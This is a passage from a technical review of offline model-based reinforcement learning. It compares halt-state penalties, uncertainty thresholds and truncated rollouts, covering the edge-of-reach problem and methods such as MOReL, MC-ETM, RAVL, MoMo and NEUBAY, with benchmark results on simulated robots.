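Even so, the Hopper policy learned from random data scored almost twice the partly trained policy's own 1,202. The model had generalized well enough for the agent to learn movements nobody had demonstrated.

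Ant's result looks much more cautious, and its return varied by only 3 points between runs. According to *SafeExplorer* (2026), a paper on training robots with a backup policy, Ant's reward includes a constant bonus of 1 per step for staying healthy. An Ant that stood still for 1,000 steps would earn about 1,000, so the agent may have learned little more than not to fall. A run with a looser threshold could show whether the halt state or the data limited the agent's return.

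### How bad the halt state must be

*MOReL* reports that the size of the halt reward was not crucial on these robots as long as it was zero or less. The rewards were mostly positive and came from moving forward, so halting already penalized the agent by cutting off all later rewards.

When rewards are negative, a halt state worth zero encourages the unknown actions it was meant to prevent. Suppose an agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal 50 steps away. With γ = 0.99, walking to the goal is worth −39.5, while taking an unknown action that leads to the halt state is worth −1, so the agent heads for the nearest unknown action. To make the goal more attractive, the designer has to set the halt state's value below about −38.9.

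Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, analyse the same problem for dangerous end states in the real environment. In their smallest example, a dangerous end is one step away, the goal is two steps away, and each step costs 1. The agent chooses the danger unless entering it pays less than −2. For tasks without discounting, they derive a general threshold:

(Rmin − Rmax) · D/C,

or the lowest ordinary reward if that is lower. Here D is the longest expected time that any policy which eventually finishes could take to do so. C is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. When actions often fail at random, C is small and the penalty has to be large. An excessive penalty has a cost too: in a small grid with lava, larger penalties made learning slower.

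The penalty also has to grow if trouble begins long before the agent reaches the bad state. A car may be going too fast to stop several seconds before it hits anything. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, assume that an agent that can no longer escape reaches an unsafe state within H steps. If the unsafe state pays −c forever, every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe one when

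c > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

| Ordinary rewards | Minimum c, H = 10 | Minimum c, H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.11 | 1.73 |
| −1 to 0 | 1.11 | 2.73 |
| −1 to 1 | 1.21 | 4.46 |

These figures use γ = 0.99. The sign of the ordinary rewards matters most when H is short. Moving the reward range down by 1 raises the minimum tenfold at H = 10, but only by a little more than half at H = 100.

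MOReL's theoretical halt state gives a reward of −1 per step when rewards lie between −1 and 1, a smaller penalty than this formula requires. An agent could receive 1 per step for ten steps and then halt, for a discounted total of −80.9. If its only alternative were to receive −1 per step forever, for a total of −100, it would choose to halt. The theorem still holds because it compares values and does not guarantee that the agent will stay within known pairs.

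*Safe Value Functions* (2021) also finds that the necessary penalty can grow exponentially with the time to failure. If ordinary rewards can be negative, making the agent more farsighted can raise the required penalty and so encourage failure. When failure is unavoidable from two states and one leads to the other, the paper recommends penalizing the earlier one. By the same reasoning, a detector that responds to the first unreliable prediction can work with a less negative halt reward than one that responds many steps later.

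Another solution is to keep ordinary rewards from going below zero. *SafeExplorer* does this at every step for Go1, a four-legged robot, so an ending worth zero can never be better than continuing.

Treating untried actions as worse than any known outcome can lead an agent to prefer a known failure. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) includes a pessimistic baseline for small grid problems that gives never-recorded actions the lowest possible value and recorded endings a value of zero. On FrozenLake, a slippery grid with holes, the baseline therefore ranks a recorded fall into a hole above any untried action. It also subtracts a penalty from rarely recorded actions. On the deterministic grids, it found the best policy at every penalty weight tested, but on FrozenLake a large weight made it worse than random because the penalty suppressed the rare recorded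 steps that reached the goal.

### An energy-based model that ends at zero

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a threshold with a soft penalty and gives the halt state a value of zero. Its method, MC-ETM, replaces the usual dynamics network with an energy function, a network that takes a state, an action and a proposed next state and returns a single number, the energy, which is low when the proposed state is plausible. MC-ETM predicts the next state by searching for one with low energy.

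Training lowers the energy of recorded next states and raises the energy of false ones. Random false states would be too easy to reject, so the program makes them by compressing a real next state into a short code, disturbing the code and expanding it again. These false states closely resemble real ones, so the network must learn a sharper boundary around the data.

If even the best proposed next state has energy above a threshold, the program sets the value of everything afterwards to zero. The paper calls this truncation, but this report calls it termination. The paper's appendix shows that the rule is equivalent to a MOReL process with a halt state worth zero. In practice, five energy networks each propose ten next states, and the program sets the value to zero only for those above the threshold. Below the threshold, MC-ETM subtracts a soft penalty for disagreement about the value of the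 next state, as MOBILE does.

A halt state worth zero could attract an agent on HalfCheetah, where a random policy earns about −280 per episode. MC-ETM prevents this by raising every negative estimate of the next state's value to zero, so continuing never looks worse than halting. The paper gives training stability as the reason for this floor. However, the floor makes the agent overestimate bad futures and leaves it unable to distinguish a slightly bad one from a terrible one.

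The proof does not quite match the program. One lemma states that termination never raises a policy's value. This is true only if the rewards lost to termination would have added up to zero or more, but the paper allows rewards as low as −Rmax. The main proof avoids the problem by subtracting the largest possible value at unknown pairs, which the program does not do. The resulting bound is also looser than MOReL's because it ignores when the best policy reaches an unknown pair. If the best policy is certain to reach one at step 500 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 200 Rmax, while MOReL's caution term allows 1.3 Rmax.

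The paper suggests the 95th percentile of energy in the training data as a default threshold, although its own experiments use a different threshold for each task. The default would flag 5% of the recorded steps as unknown. This may be acceptable for MC-ETM's five-step rollouts. If rollouts stayed on familiar steps and flags were independent, 77% of five-step rollouts would finish without a flag, but almost none of the 400-step rollouts that MOReL plans for Hopper would. A threshold that works for short rollouts can therefore be far too strict for long ones.

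MC-ETM averaged 80.8 on the twelve D4RL datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE, which has no such threshold. Tests that removed MC-ETM's two safeguards one at a time measured how much each contributed on the medium datasets.

| Body | Both safeguards | No termination | No soft penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 107.0 | 93.5 | 69.3 |
| Walker2d | 92.7 | 89.5 | 66.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 76.9 | 73.6 | 54.9 |

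Removing termination lowered the score by 3 to 14 points, while removing the soft penalty lowered it by 22 to 38. The paper's explanation for the larger drop is that a policy restrained only by the threshold still exploits errors in ambiguous regions that the threshold does not remove. MOReL's tolerance term permits this kind of exploitation. But a halt state worth zero may also have been too mild to keep the agent away from high-energy regions. The paper does not include a run with the same threshold and a strongly negative halt reward, which could separate the two explanations.

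## Truncated rollouts and the states at their edge

Designers truncate simulated rollouts to keep the model's errors from building up. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) showed that agents can learn well from rollouts of only a few steps, and later methods stop a rollout wherever the uncertainty score is high. But truncation also makes the agent rely on value estimates for the states where rollouts end, which it may never get to correct. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that, for this reason, offline agents' scores collapsed on five of nine datasets when the agents were given a perfect dynamics model.

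### What the last state is worth

One extra symbol in the update rule separates termination from truncation. The target for a simulated step is

r + γ(1 − d)·Q(s′,a′),

where a′ is the action the policy would choose in s′, and d is 1 if the episode has terminated and 0 otherwise. Termination therefore removes the value network's estimate from the target, and truncation keeps it.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever and γ = 0.99, so the true value is 100. A rollout of five steps collects discounted rewards of 4.9. If the program treats the last state as terminal, with a value of zero, the total is 95 too low. If it truncates the rollout instead, the total is 4.9 + 0.951 × V, where V is the value network's estimate for the last state. This total is correct if V is 100, but if the network wrongly predicts 200, the total is 195.

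A five-step rollout therefore passes on 95% of any error in the last value. A rollout of 100 steps would pass on 37%, and one of 500 steps less than 1%, but the model's errors would have many more steps to build up. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) presents this as the basic dilemma in choosing a rollout length, since short rollouts accumulate errors from bootstrapping and long ones accumulate errors from the dynamics model.

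### A fixed number of steps

MBPO, by Janner and colleagues, is the basis for MOPO and many later offline methods. Earlier agents often started each rollout at the beginning of an episode, so they needed long rollouts to practise the later stages. MBPO starts rollouts from states the agent has visited in the real environment, so thousands of short rollouts can together cover a long task.

Janner and colleagues derived a bound to guide the choice of the rollout length k. It simplifies to

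J(π) ≥ Jₖ(π) − 2r_max · [ γᵏ·ε_π/(1−γ)² + k·ε_m/(1−γ) ],

where Jₖ(π) is the return under the short-rollout scheme. The term ε_π measures how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error on the states that the new policy visits. Lengthening the rollout from k to k+1 tightens the bound as long as ε_m is smaller than γᵏ·ε_π. If γ = 0.99 and ε_m is half of ε_π, the best length is 69 steps. If the model's error is larger than the change in policy, the best length is zero, which means not using the model at all.

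In a first version of the bound, the researchers assumed that the model's error under the new policy could exceed its error on the old data by 2ε_π, which makes the best rollout length always zero. They then measured how the error actually grew as the policy changed, and found that models trained on more data generalized better to new policies, which can justify rollouts longer than zero. The bound still has no term for errors in the value network's estimate of the last state's value.

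The best rollout lengths in the MBPO experiments were much shorter than 69 steps. On Hopper, a schedule that grew from 1 step to 15 worked best, and single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for rollouts of 200 steps, but agents trained on them did worse, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate to be useful. There was little sign of exploitation. A trained policy's returns in the Hopper model closely tracked its real returns, and across all the environments the models tended to underestimate real returns. But MBPO is an online method, so an agent that overrates a state can visit it and correct the estimate, which an offline agent using the same short rollouts can't do.

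### Stopping where the score is high

A fixed rollout length treats the model as equally reliable everywhere. In *Trust the Model When It Is Confident*, Pan, He and colleagues (2020) instead rank the simulated steps in each batch by uncertainty score and keep only those with the lowest scores. In rollouts of several steps, the share they keep shrinks at each step and averages a quarter. Their method, M2AC, also subtracts a very small soft penalty from the steps it keeps.

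Ranking predictions by score works even when the score has the wrong scale, but it keeps the same share of a batch whether the predictions are all good or all bad. In the M2AC paper's tests, MBPO's performance fell quickly as rollouts grew longer than one step, while M2AC's could improve.

Pan and colleagues compared ending a rollout at a rejected step with continuing it and discarding only the rejected steps. Continuing gave better policies, which they attribute to more varied simulated experience. Continuing is also safer when rejected steps are discarded than under a soft penalty. In the earlier example of the fallen robot, the program would discard the false recovery step. The later steps could still teach the agent to walk, but no update would carry their rewards directly back to the fallen state.

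In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) propose MACURA, which adjusts its own threshold. Every rollout starts from a real state, so its first-step score indicates how much uncertainty is normal for the current model. MACURA takes the 95th percentile of these scores in each batch, averages it over all batches so far and multiplies the average by a scale factor the designer chooses. A rollout ends when its score reaches this threshold, or after ten steps. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* drops the fixed cap on rollout length and sets its threshold at a quantile of the scores on the dataset.

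On Humanoid, a simulated human body, MACURA's threshold started high and fell as the model improved. Two fixed thresholds each made learning unstable, at different stages of training. A scale factor that made the threshold too loose allowed exploitation, as Frauenknecht and colleagues expected. They were more surprised that one that made it too strict also made learning unstable, and they suspect that the value networks overfitted to a narrow set of simulated steps. Performance dropped substantially when they replaced the threshold with M2AC's ranking.

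Both of these methods keep collecting real experience. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2024) applies a threshold offline and needs no ensemble. Its method, MoMo, trains a single network to give each state and action a certainty between 0 and 1, where 1 means a close match to the recordings. MoMo multiplies the certainties along a rollout and stops the rollout when the product falls below 0.95, so a series of slightly unfamiliar steps can end a rollout even if no single step would. If every step has a certainty of 0.99, the rollout stops at the sixth step, and at 0.999 it stops at the 52nd.

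MoMo used the same settings on all twelve D4RL running and hopping datasets and averaged 80.9, about the same as MOBILE. Lowering the threshold to allow longer rollouts reduced its scores, which the researchers attribute to overestimated values spreading through training.

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt write that MoMo neither bootstraps nor terminates where it truncates a rollout, because it leaves out the step at which the rollout stops. But in their algorithm as written, the previous step stays in the training data, and its target uses the value of the state where the rollout stopped. If the algorithm rejects every action the policy tries in that state, no simulated step ever corrects that value. M2AC and MACURA also discard rejected steps, so they can leave such a value uncorrected until the agent collects real data in that state.

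As another safeguard, MoMo penalizes the next state's value when the policy's action there is unfamiliar. Removing this penalty lowered the total score by 12.5%, and on Hopper's medium-replay data the score fell from 104.0 to 68.1. The penalty may be what stops values from growing at the point where rollouts end.

### Truncation outside policy training

Truncation carries less of this risk when no value network is learning from the rollouts. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* uses it while training the dynamics model on sequences of its own predictions. A sequence stops when the ensemble's disagreement reaches a threshold. After a warm-up period, the researchers set this threshold to the ensemble's typical disagreement at the second predicted step.

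Training the model of a four-legged robot this way took 72% fewer prediction steps than training on fixed sequences of 32 steps. The finished model was slightly more accurate over 160 steps, with an error of 0.389 against 0.429. Always stopping at 8 steps saved almost as much computation but raised the 160-step error to 0.458. The researchers used a soft penalty when training a policy in the finished model.

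Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use truncation after training. They make an agent trained by MBPO plan before every action, so that it copes better when the robot's body or surroundings differ from those in training. The agent simulates candidate plans in the learned model, and the method shifts each predicted state slightly toward lower value. A rollout stops when the ensemble's predictions differ too much.

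On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, planning with truncation made the original policy more robust, while planning without it did worse than not planning at all. Herremans and colleagues made this comparison on only one task, but the two versions differ only in the truncation, so the result is fairly direct evidence that cutting rollouts short can prevent exploitation. The value network no longer changes during planning, so a wrong estimate at the last state can cause a bad decision but cannot feed back into further training.

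### Agents that failed with a perfect model

If the penalties in MOPO and MOBILE work by guarding against errors in the dynamics model, a more accurate model should give a better policy. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving the rest of the method, including its short rollouts, unchanged.

The true simulator has no uncertainty, so every uncertainty penalty becomes zero and the methods all reduce to the same algorithm. The table gives normalized scores for MOBILE and for RAVL, which Sims and colleagues propose instead.

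| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
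| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

MOBILE's average score fell from 96.7 to 38.5 when a perfect model replaced its learned one. The drop varied greatly between robots. Two of the HalfCheetah scores barely changed, while all three Walker2d scores fell below 8.

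An offline designer does not know how accurate the model is. If they knew it was perfect, they would run full-length episodes, which amounts to ordinary online training, and the problem would disappear. The result means someone who improves the model but keeps the old settings may get a much worse policy.

### Values that no update corrects

The failure comes from what Sims and colleagues call edge-of-reach states, which some policy can reach at the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach earlier. Suppose the recordings cover positions 0 to 10 on a line, the agent moves at most one position per step, and rollouts last five steps. A rollout can reach position 15 only by starting at 10 and moving forward at every step, so 15 can only be a rollout's last state.

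The training data then contain steps that end at position 15 but none that start there. The program uses the value of 15 to update the value of 14, but never updates the value of 15. More rollouts do not help, because every rollout stops before the agent can act from 15. If the network overestimates the value of 15, the policy learns to go there.

Discounting alone would shrink such an error slightly each time an update passed it back to an earlier state. But the error can grow if raising the earlier state's estimate also raises the later one's, which can happen because neighbouring states share the network's layers. Suppose all rewards are zero, the discount factor is 0.99, and the estimate for the last state is always 10% higher than the estimate for the state before it. Each round of updates sets the earlier estimate to 0.99 times the later one, which is 1.1 × 0.99 = 1.089 times its own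 previous value, and the later estimate rises with it. After 100 rounds, both have grown about 5,000-fold without any reward. Updates at the last state would counteract this growth by comparing its estimate with what actually follows, but the rollouts never supply the data for them.

This kind of growth also occurs with learned models. When Sims and colleagues trained agents in a learned model without a penalty, value estimates rose above 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, rewards would have to be around 10⁸ per step to produce such values on their own. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, the average reward in the model was 3.96 per step, the same as under the true dynamics. False rewards from the model therefore cannot explain the estimates. A model error could still contribute by predicting a next state that the real robot could never reach and on which the value network has not been trained.

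### The two-dimensional test

To isolate the cause, Sims and colleagues built a small problem in which the state is a point on a plane and each action moves the point. Episodes start inside a square and normally last 30 steps. The agent trained on the true dynamics, but its rollouts lasted only 10 steps.

For the first 25 rounds of training, the agent's return rose. The policy then began to move toward places it had not tried, where the value network's errors were uncorrected. After about 160 rounds, its rollouts reached the edge-of-reach states. Value estimates grew without limit and the return collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the rewards.

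The researchers then repeated the training but replaced the learned values with the correct ones at edge-of-reach states only. This changed the values of 0.4% of the states in training, and the agent learned to collect the reward. Nothing else had changed, so the result is strong evidence that false values at the edge caused the failure. The correction isn't practical in offline training because the designer doesn't know the correct values.

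### RAVL

Reach-Aware Value Learning, or RAVL, trains several value networks and uses the lowest prediction for the next state in every target. The networks have no training data at edge-of-reach states, so their predictions tend to differ there, and the lowest is well below the average. In the two-dimensional problem, the spread between the networks was much larger at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL did about as well as the version with the correct values. RAVL needs no uncertainty score for the dynamics model.

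RAVL uses EDAC's ensemble minimum and the term that keeps its networks diverse, but it trains on different data. EDAC trains on recorded actions, so its networks can disagree about any action that departs from the recordings. In RAVL's rollouts, the current policy chooses the actions, so the networks also train on new actions. They disagree mainly about states that appear only at the end of a rollout, which leaves the agent freer to depart from the recorded behaviour. On HalfCheetah, RAVL scored 78.7 to EDAC's 65.9 with the medium data, and 74.9 to 61.3 with the medium-replay data.

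Over all twelve running and hopping datasets, RAVL averaged 77.3 with a learned model, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 76.0 for EDAC. RAVL scored higher than MOBILE on average only with the true simulator, where it averaged 96.0 on the nine datasets in the table. That comparison is slightly uneven because Sims and colleagues adjusted the weight of RAVL's diversity term for the true simulator. MOBILE had no equivalent setting to adjust, since its penalty weight has no effect there.

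For the Hopper and Walker2d datasets in the table, RAVL's rollouts lasted only one step, so every simulated step started from a recorded state and any new state it led to was at the edge. RAVL's high scores on these datasets mean that the minimum can control the values of edge states even when no simulated step starts from a new state.

### Did earlier penalties work by accident?

Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier methods were mostly solving the edge-of-reach problem by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the recordings, where dynamics models also tend to be less certain. A penalty for model uncertainty would then lower the value of going to the edge, even if the model's predictions on the way there were correct.

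The best evidence for this on D4RL is that RAVL does nearly as well as MOBILE without any penalty for model uncertainty. MOPO's penalty correlated only modestly with the spread of RAVL's value networks, at 0.49 on Hopper's medium-replay data, 0.43 on Walker2d's medium-expert data and 0.27 on HalfCheetah's medium data. Even at 0.49, one quantity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

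A correlation could also mean the opposite, that RAVL protects the agent from some model errors by accident, just as MOPO's penalty may protect it from false values at the edge. If a model error sends a simulated robot to an impossible state, RAVL's value networks may give that state different values, which would lower RAVL's estimate of it.

Sims and colleagues note that the edge-of-reach problem dominates on the main offline benchmarks because dynamics models for them are already highly accurate. Where models are worse, they expect model error to be a problem too. Consistent with this, in their experiments on V-D4RL, a benchmark in which agents learn from images, RAVL did better with the penalty for model uncertainty than without it.

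False values at the edge cannot explain the exploitation in MOReL's Hopper test without a halt state or in the weakly penalized training of the four-legged robot. In both, the predicted rewards were too high, so an accurate value network would not have prevented the exploitation.

The claim is therefore convincing for short rollouts on D4RL but unproven beyond them. It also means that a penalty can score well on D4RL by lowering values at the edge, even if it detects errors in the dynamics poorly. The retuned version of MOPO fits this account. Its search often chose rollouts of more than 40 steps. At γ = 0.99, discounting leaves 65% of an error in the last value after 43 steps, compared with 95% after the original five. The retuned penalties were also heavier, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much the longer rollouts helped.

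### How the blind spot moves to the cut-off

A dynamics model can be accurate at an edge-of-reach state. In the test with the true simulator, every prediction was correct, so the right uncertainty score was zero. The error was in the value network, which an uncertainty score for the dynamics model does not measure.

The agent maximizes a predicted return made up of two learned parts, the model's rewards up to the cut-off and the value network's estimate of the return after it. If "the model" includes both parts, the cut-off is a blind spot, because the predicted return is badly wrong there while the uncertainty score is low. Shortening the rollouts reduces errors in the predicted rewards but makes the agent depend more on the value estimate, whose errors the score does not reflect.

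When a rollout is cut at an uncertainty threshold, the high uncertainty score indicates that the region is unfamiliar. Truncation still uses the value network's estimate for the last state, even though that network may have as little data there as the dynamics model. A halt state avoids this by assigning a fixed low value instead. RAVL keeps the estimate but lowers it where the value networks disagree, which does not correct errors they share.

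## One agent tested with both a penalty and a truncation threshold

Penalties and truncated rollouts are hard to compare because the agents that use them usually differ in many other ways. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* avoids this problem by testing both on one agent, NEUBAY. By default, NEUBAY has no uncertainty penalty and stops a simulated rollout only when the uncertainty score exceeds every score in the dataset. On twelve D4RL datasets, a small penalty barely changed the average result, and the largest lowered it by 28%. Stopping rollouts earlier lowered the average by up to 72%, because the agent then relied more on value estimates that no simulated step had corrected.

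### Practice in a hundred models

NEUBAY looks for the policy with the best average return over many models that fit the data, unlike RAMBO, which prepares a policy for the worst such model. It trains 128 neural networks on the dataset, keeps the 100 that predict held-out steps best, and treats each one as a possible version of the real environment. Each rollout uses a single network from start to finish, whereas MOPO and similar methods pick a network at random for every step.

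At the start of a rollout, the agent has no information about which network is generating it, but the results of its actions provide clues. NEUBAY's policy therefore uses a recurrent network as a memory of the episode so far. Training can teach the policy to try an action, observe the result and adjust its later actions. In the real environment, the same memory lets the agent adapt during an episode without retraining.

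The uncertainty score is the spread of the networks' predictions, and the designer sets the truncation threshold as a quantile of the scores in the dataset. With a quantile of 0.9, a rollout stops at the first step whose score is higher than 90% of those in the dataset. The standard quantile is 1.0, which sets the threshold at the highest score in the dataset. That threshold also worked best in MOReL's test on Hopper. When a score exceeds the threshold, MOReL's agent enters a halt state, while NEUBAY stops the rollout and keeps the value network's estimate of the last state.

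### A bandit with one untried arm

The researchers first tested the idea on a bandit with two arms, each paying 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The dataset contains 1,000 pulls of the first arm, which pays half the time, and none of the second. At test time the agent makes 100 pulls, and the second arm pays with probability 0.01, 0.3, 0.55, 0.7 or 0.99. The networks' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second arm as for the first, with some predicting that the second arm is better and others that it is worse.

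Suppose the uncertainty score is 0.02 for the first arm and 0.2 for the second, and the most favourable network predicts that the second arm always pays. With a penalty weight of λ, pulling the first arm is worth 0.5 − 0.02λ and pulling the second is worth at most 1 − 0.2λ. Once λ exceeds about 2.8, the first arm is better under every network, so training gives the agent no reason to try the second. It pulls the first arm 100 times and earns 0.5 per pull, even if the second arm pays 99% of the time. Heavy penalties also kept the agent on the first arm in the experiment, whatever the second was worth.

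The penalty also stays the same however much the agent learns, because the score depends only on the arm. The fiftieth pull gets the same penalty as the first, even though by then the agent has seen how often the arm gives a reward.

Without a penalty, the agent tries the second arm briefly and then settles on one of the two. Suppose it makes ten trial pulls and then always chooses correctly. It earns 0.45 per pull instead of 0.5 if the second arm pays 1% of the time, and 0.99 if the second arm pays 99% of the time. The experiment also showed small losses when the second arm was worse and large gains when it was much better.

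Two features of the bandit favour this agent. A bad pull does little harm and the agent can return to the first arm immediately, whereas a robot that tries an unfamiliar movement may fall. The agent also explores only because some networks happened to predict a high payoff for the second arm. With no data on that arm, their predictions depend on their random initialization and how they generalize. If all of them had predicted a low payoff, the agent would have ignored the arm, as a penalized agent does.

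The researchers also prove that the best policy for the average case can beat the best policy for the worst case by a definite margin. The proof relies on constructing a suitable dataset from a similar bandit, so it does not show how common such datasets are in practice.

### Long rollouts in place of a penalty

Without a penalty, little stops the value network from overrating edge-of-reach states, which appear only at the end of rollouts. NEUBAY's main protection is to make the rollouts long. Suppose the estimate for the last state is wrong by ε, and each update on the way back to the first state adds an error of at most δ. After H steps, the error at the first state is at most

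δ(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) + γᴴε.

Longer rollouts shrink the second term but increase the first. With γ = 0.99, the first term is about 3δ after 3 steps, 47δ after 64 and 99δ after 512, so long rollouts help only if the updates are accurate.

The formula compares the estimate with the policy's value in the learned model, so it leaves out the model's own errors, which build up over long rollouts. NEUBAY guards against these errors with the truncation threshold and with layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal features to a fixed size at each step and so limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. The researchers compared models with and without layer normalization in 18 combinations of training and test data. The worst errors exploded in 16 of the combinations without it and in none with it.

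These defences allow much longer rollouts than the 1 or 5 steps of the original MOPO. In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

NEUBAY still has some built-in pessimism. It trains ten value networks and computes each target from the lower of the estimates given by two networks picked at random. Real recordings also make up a large share of its training data, usually half or more, and the researchers describe this as a softened form of regularization. They therefore claim only that NEUBAY has no *explicit* conservatism, meaning pessimism that a designer adds on purpose.

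### The two sweeps

For the penalty tests, the researchers divided each uncertainty score by the dataset's average score. A weight of 1 therefore subtracts 1 from the reward at a step of average uncertainty. Each sweep changed one setting and left the other at its standard value. These are the average normalized scores on the twelve D4RL running and hopping datasets:

| Penalty weight λ | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
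|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |

| Truncation quantile | 1.0 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |

Grouping the results by type of data and by robot shows that raising λ and lowering the quantile hurt performance in different ways, even though both seem to make the agent more cautious.

| Datasets | Standard settings | λ = 5 | Quantile 0.9 |
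|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.9 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| Medium-replay | 94.0 | 51.2 | 16.1 |
| Medium | 79.7 | 67.1 | 21.4 |
| Medium-expert | 114.9 | 104.6 | 37.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 74.3 | 51.1 | 60.0 |
| Hopper | 76.0 | 55.6 | 4.0 |
| Walker2d | 90.1 | 65.5 | 3.7 |

The damage from a heavy penalty depends mostly on the data. The agent loses 79% of its score on the random data but only 9% on the medium-expert data. Excessive caution would produce this pattern, since staying close to the recorded behavior works well when that behavior is good.

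Good recordings protect much less against an early cut-off. On the medium-expert data, the agent with a quantile of 0.9 scored 1.8 on Hopper and 1.1 on Walker2d, but its 109.6 on HalfCheetah was as good as with the standard setting. Similarly, when Sims and colleagues gave MOBILE a perfect dynamics model and kept its short rollouts, its performance held up fairly well on HalfCheetah but collapsed on Walker2d.

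In the failed runs, the value estimates were far higher than the returns the policies earned. A quantile of 0.9 limited rollouts to roughly 1 to 10 steps, which is short enough to bring back the edge-of-reach problem.

A test with fixed rollout lengths supports this explanation. Averaged over the same twelve datasets, rollouts of 256 steps scored 70.6, rollouts of 10 steps 24.8 and rollouts of 3 steps 14.8. None of these rollouts used the uncertainty score, yet the short ones did about as badly as those with an early cut-off, so their length must be the main cause. The standard threshold still scored about 10 points more than a fixed length of 256 steps, which suggests that stopping where the model is uncertain also helps.

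Taking the minimum over two value networks did not prevent the collapse. When the researchers replaced NEUBAY's policy training with standard SAC, which also uses the lower of two estimates, the average fell from 70.3 at a quantile of 1.0 to 23.6 at 0.9. RAVL does well with short rollouts, but it takes the minimum over an ensemble that its designers deliberately made more diverse.

Without enough pessimism from another source, a stricter truncation threshold makes the agent less safe, even though it keeps more doubtful predictions out of the training data. A stricter halt threshold lowers the agent's estimates instead. In MOReL's test on Hopper, lowering the threshold pushed the predicted return below the true return, because the agent gave everything beyond the threshold a low value.

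The NEUBAY paper does not test a halt state, though one would be simple to add by keeping the same threshold and replacing the value estimate after it with a fixed low number. It also does not combine a penalty with an early cut-off, so its sweeps do not show how large a penalty would make short rollouts safe. MOPO, MOBILE and MoMo combine the two and do not collapse in this way.

The tuning also makes the size of the losses uncertain. For each dataset, the researchers chose the learning rate of the memory and the share of real data by running policies in the true simulator. They tuned these settings with no penalty and a quantile of 1.0, then kept them for the sweeps. An agent with a penalty or short rollouts might have recovered some of its score if these settings had been tuned for it. The researchers suggest a lower learning rate or discount factor as a remedy for overestimation.

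### Where a penalty helped

Small penalties barely changed the average score, but their effects varied widely between datasets. On Hopper's medium data, NEUBAY scored 54.2 without a penalty and 105.8 with λ = 0.2, close to the best results of other methods. The useful range was narrow, with scores of 52.2 at λ = 0.04 and 74.0 at λ = 1. On Walker2d's medium data, λ = 0.2 lowered the score from 106.4 to 77.9. Across the eleven datasets other than Hopper's medium data, λ = 0.2 lowered the average from 82.5 to 78.1. The overall averages, 80.1 without a penalty and 80.4 with λ = 0.2, are close only because of that one dataset.

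The medium recordings cover a narrow range of behaviour, and NEUBAY was generally weak on narrow data. The researchers ran it on 33 datasets and counted how often its score was statistically indistinguishable from the best published score.

| Type of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

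They suggest that the ensemble may represent the possible environments poorly when coverage is narrow. NEUBAY also failed on some low-quality data, scoring zero on three of the eleven datasets, all from robot-hand tasks.

On the AntMaze tasks, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, while LEQ, a conservative model-based method, averaged 64.9. NEUBAY made almost no progress in the two largest mazes. The agent often stayed near the start or ran into walls. The researchers blame the lack of any reward before the goal, which gives the agent nothing to learn from, and the difficulty of predicting collisions.

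On the four mazes where NEUBAY had some success, a penalty of λ = 0.04 cut the average score from 43.2 to 5.0. Cutting rollouts off early did less harm there than on the running tasks. With a quantile of 0.9, the average was 32.7 and the score on the simplest maze rose from 66.1 to 86.0, so short rollouts without a penalty don't fail on every task.

### Current methods with a penalty

NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the twelve D4RL datasets, about the same as MOBILE's 80.0. VIPO, the best conservative method in the comparison, averaged 83.6. Its strongest version keeps MOBILE's penalty and policy training and changes only how the dynamics model learns, so its lead over MOBILE comes from a better model. On NeoRL, a benchmark with the same robots but narrower recordings, NEUBAY averaged 64.7 and VIPO 73.3. Differences of a few points mean little, because most of the other methods' scores come from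 earlier publications with different amounts of training, and some of NEUBAY's scores vary greatly between runs.

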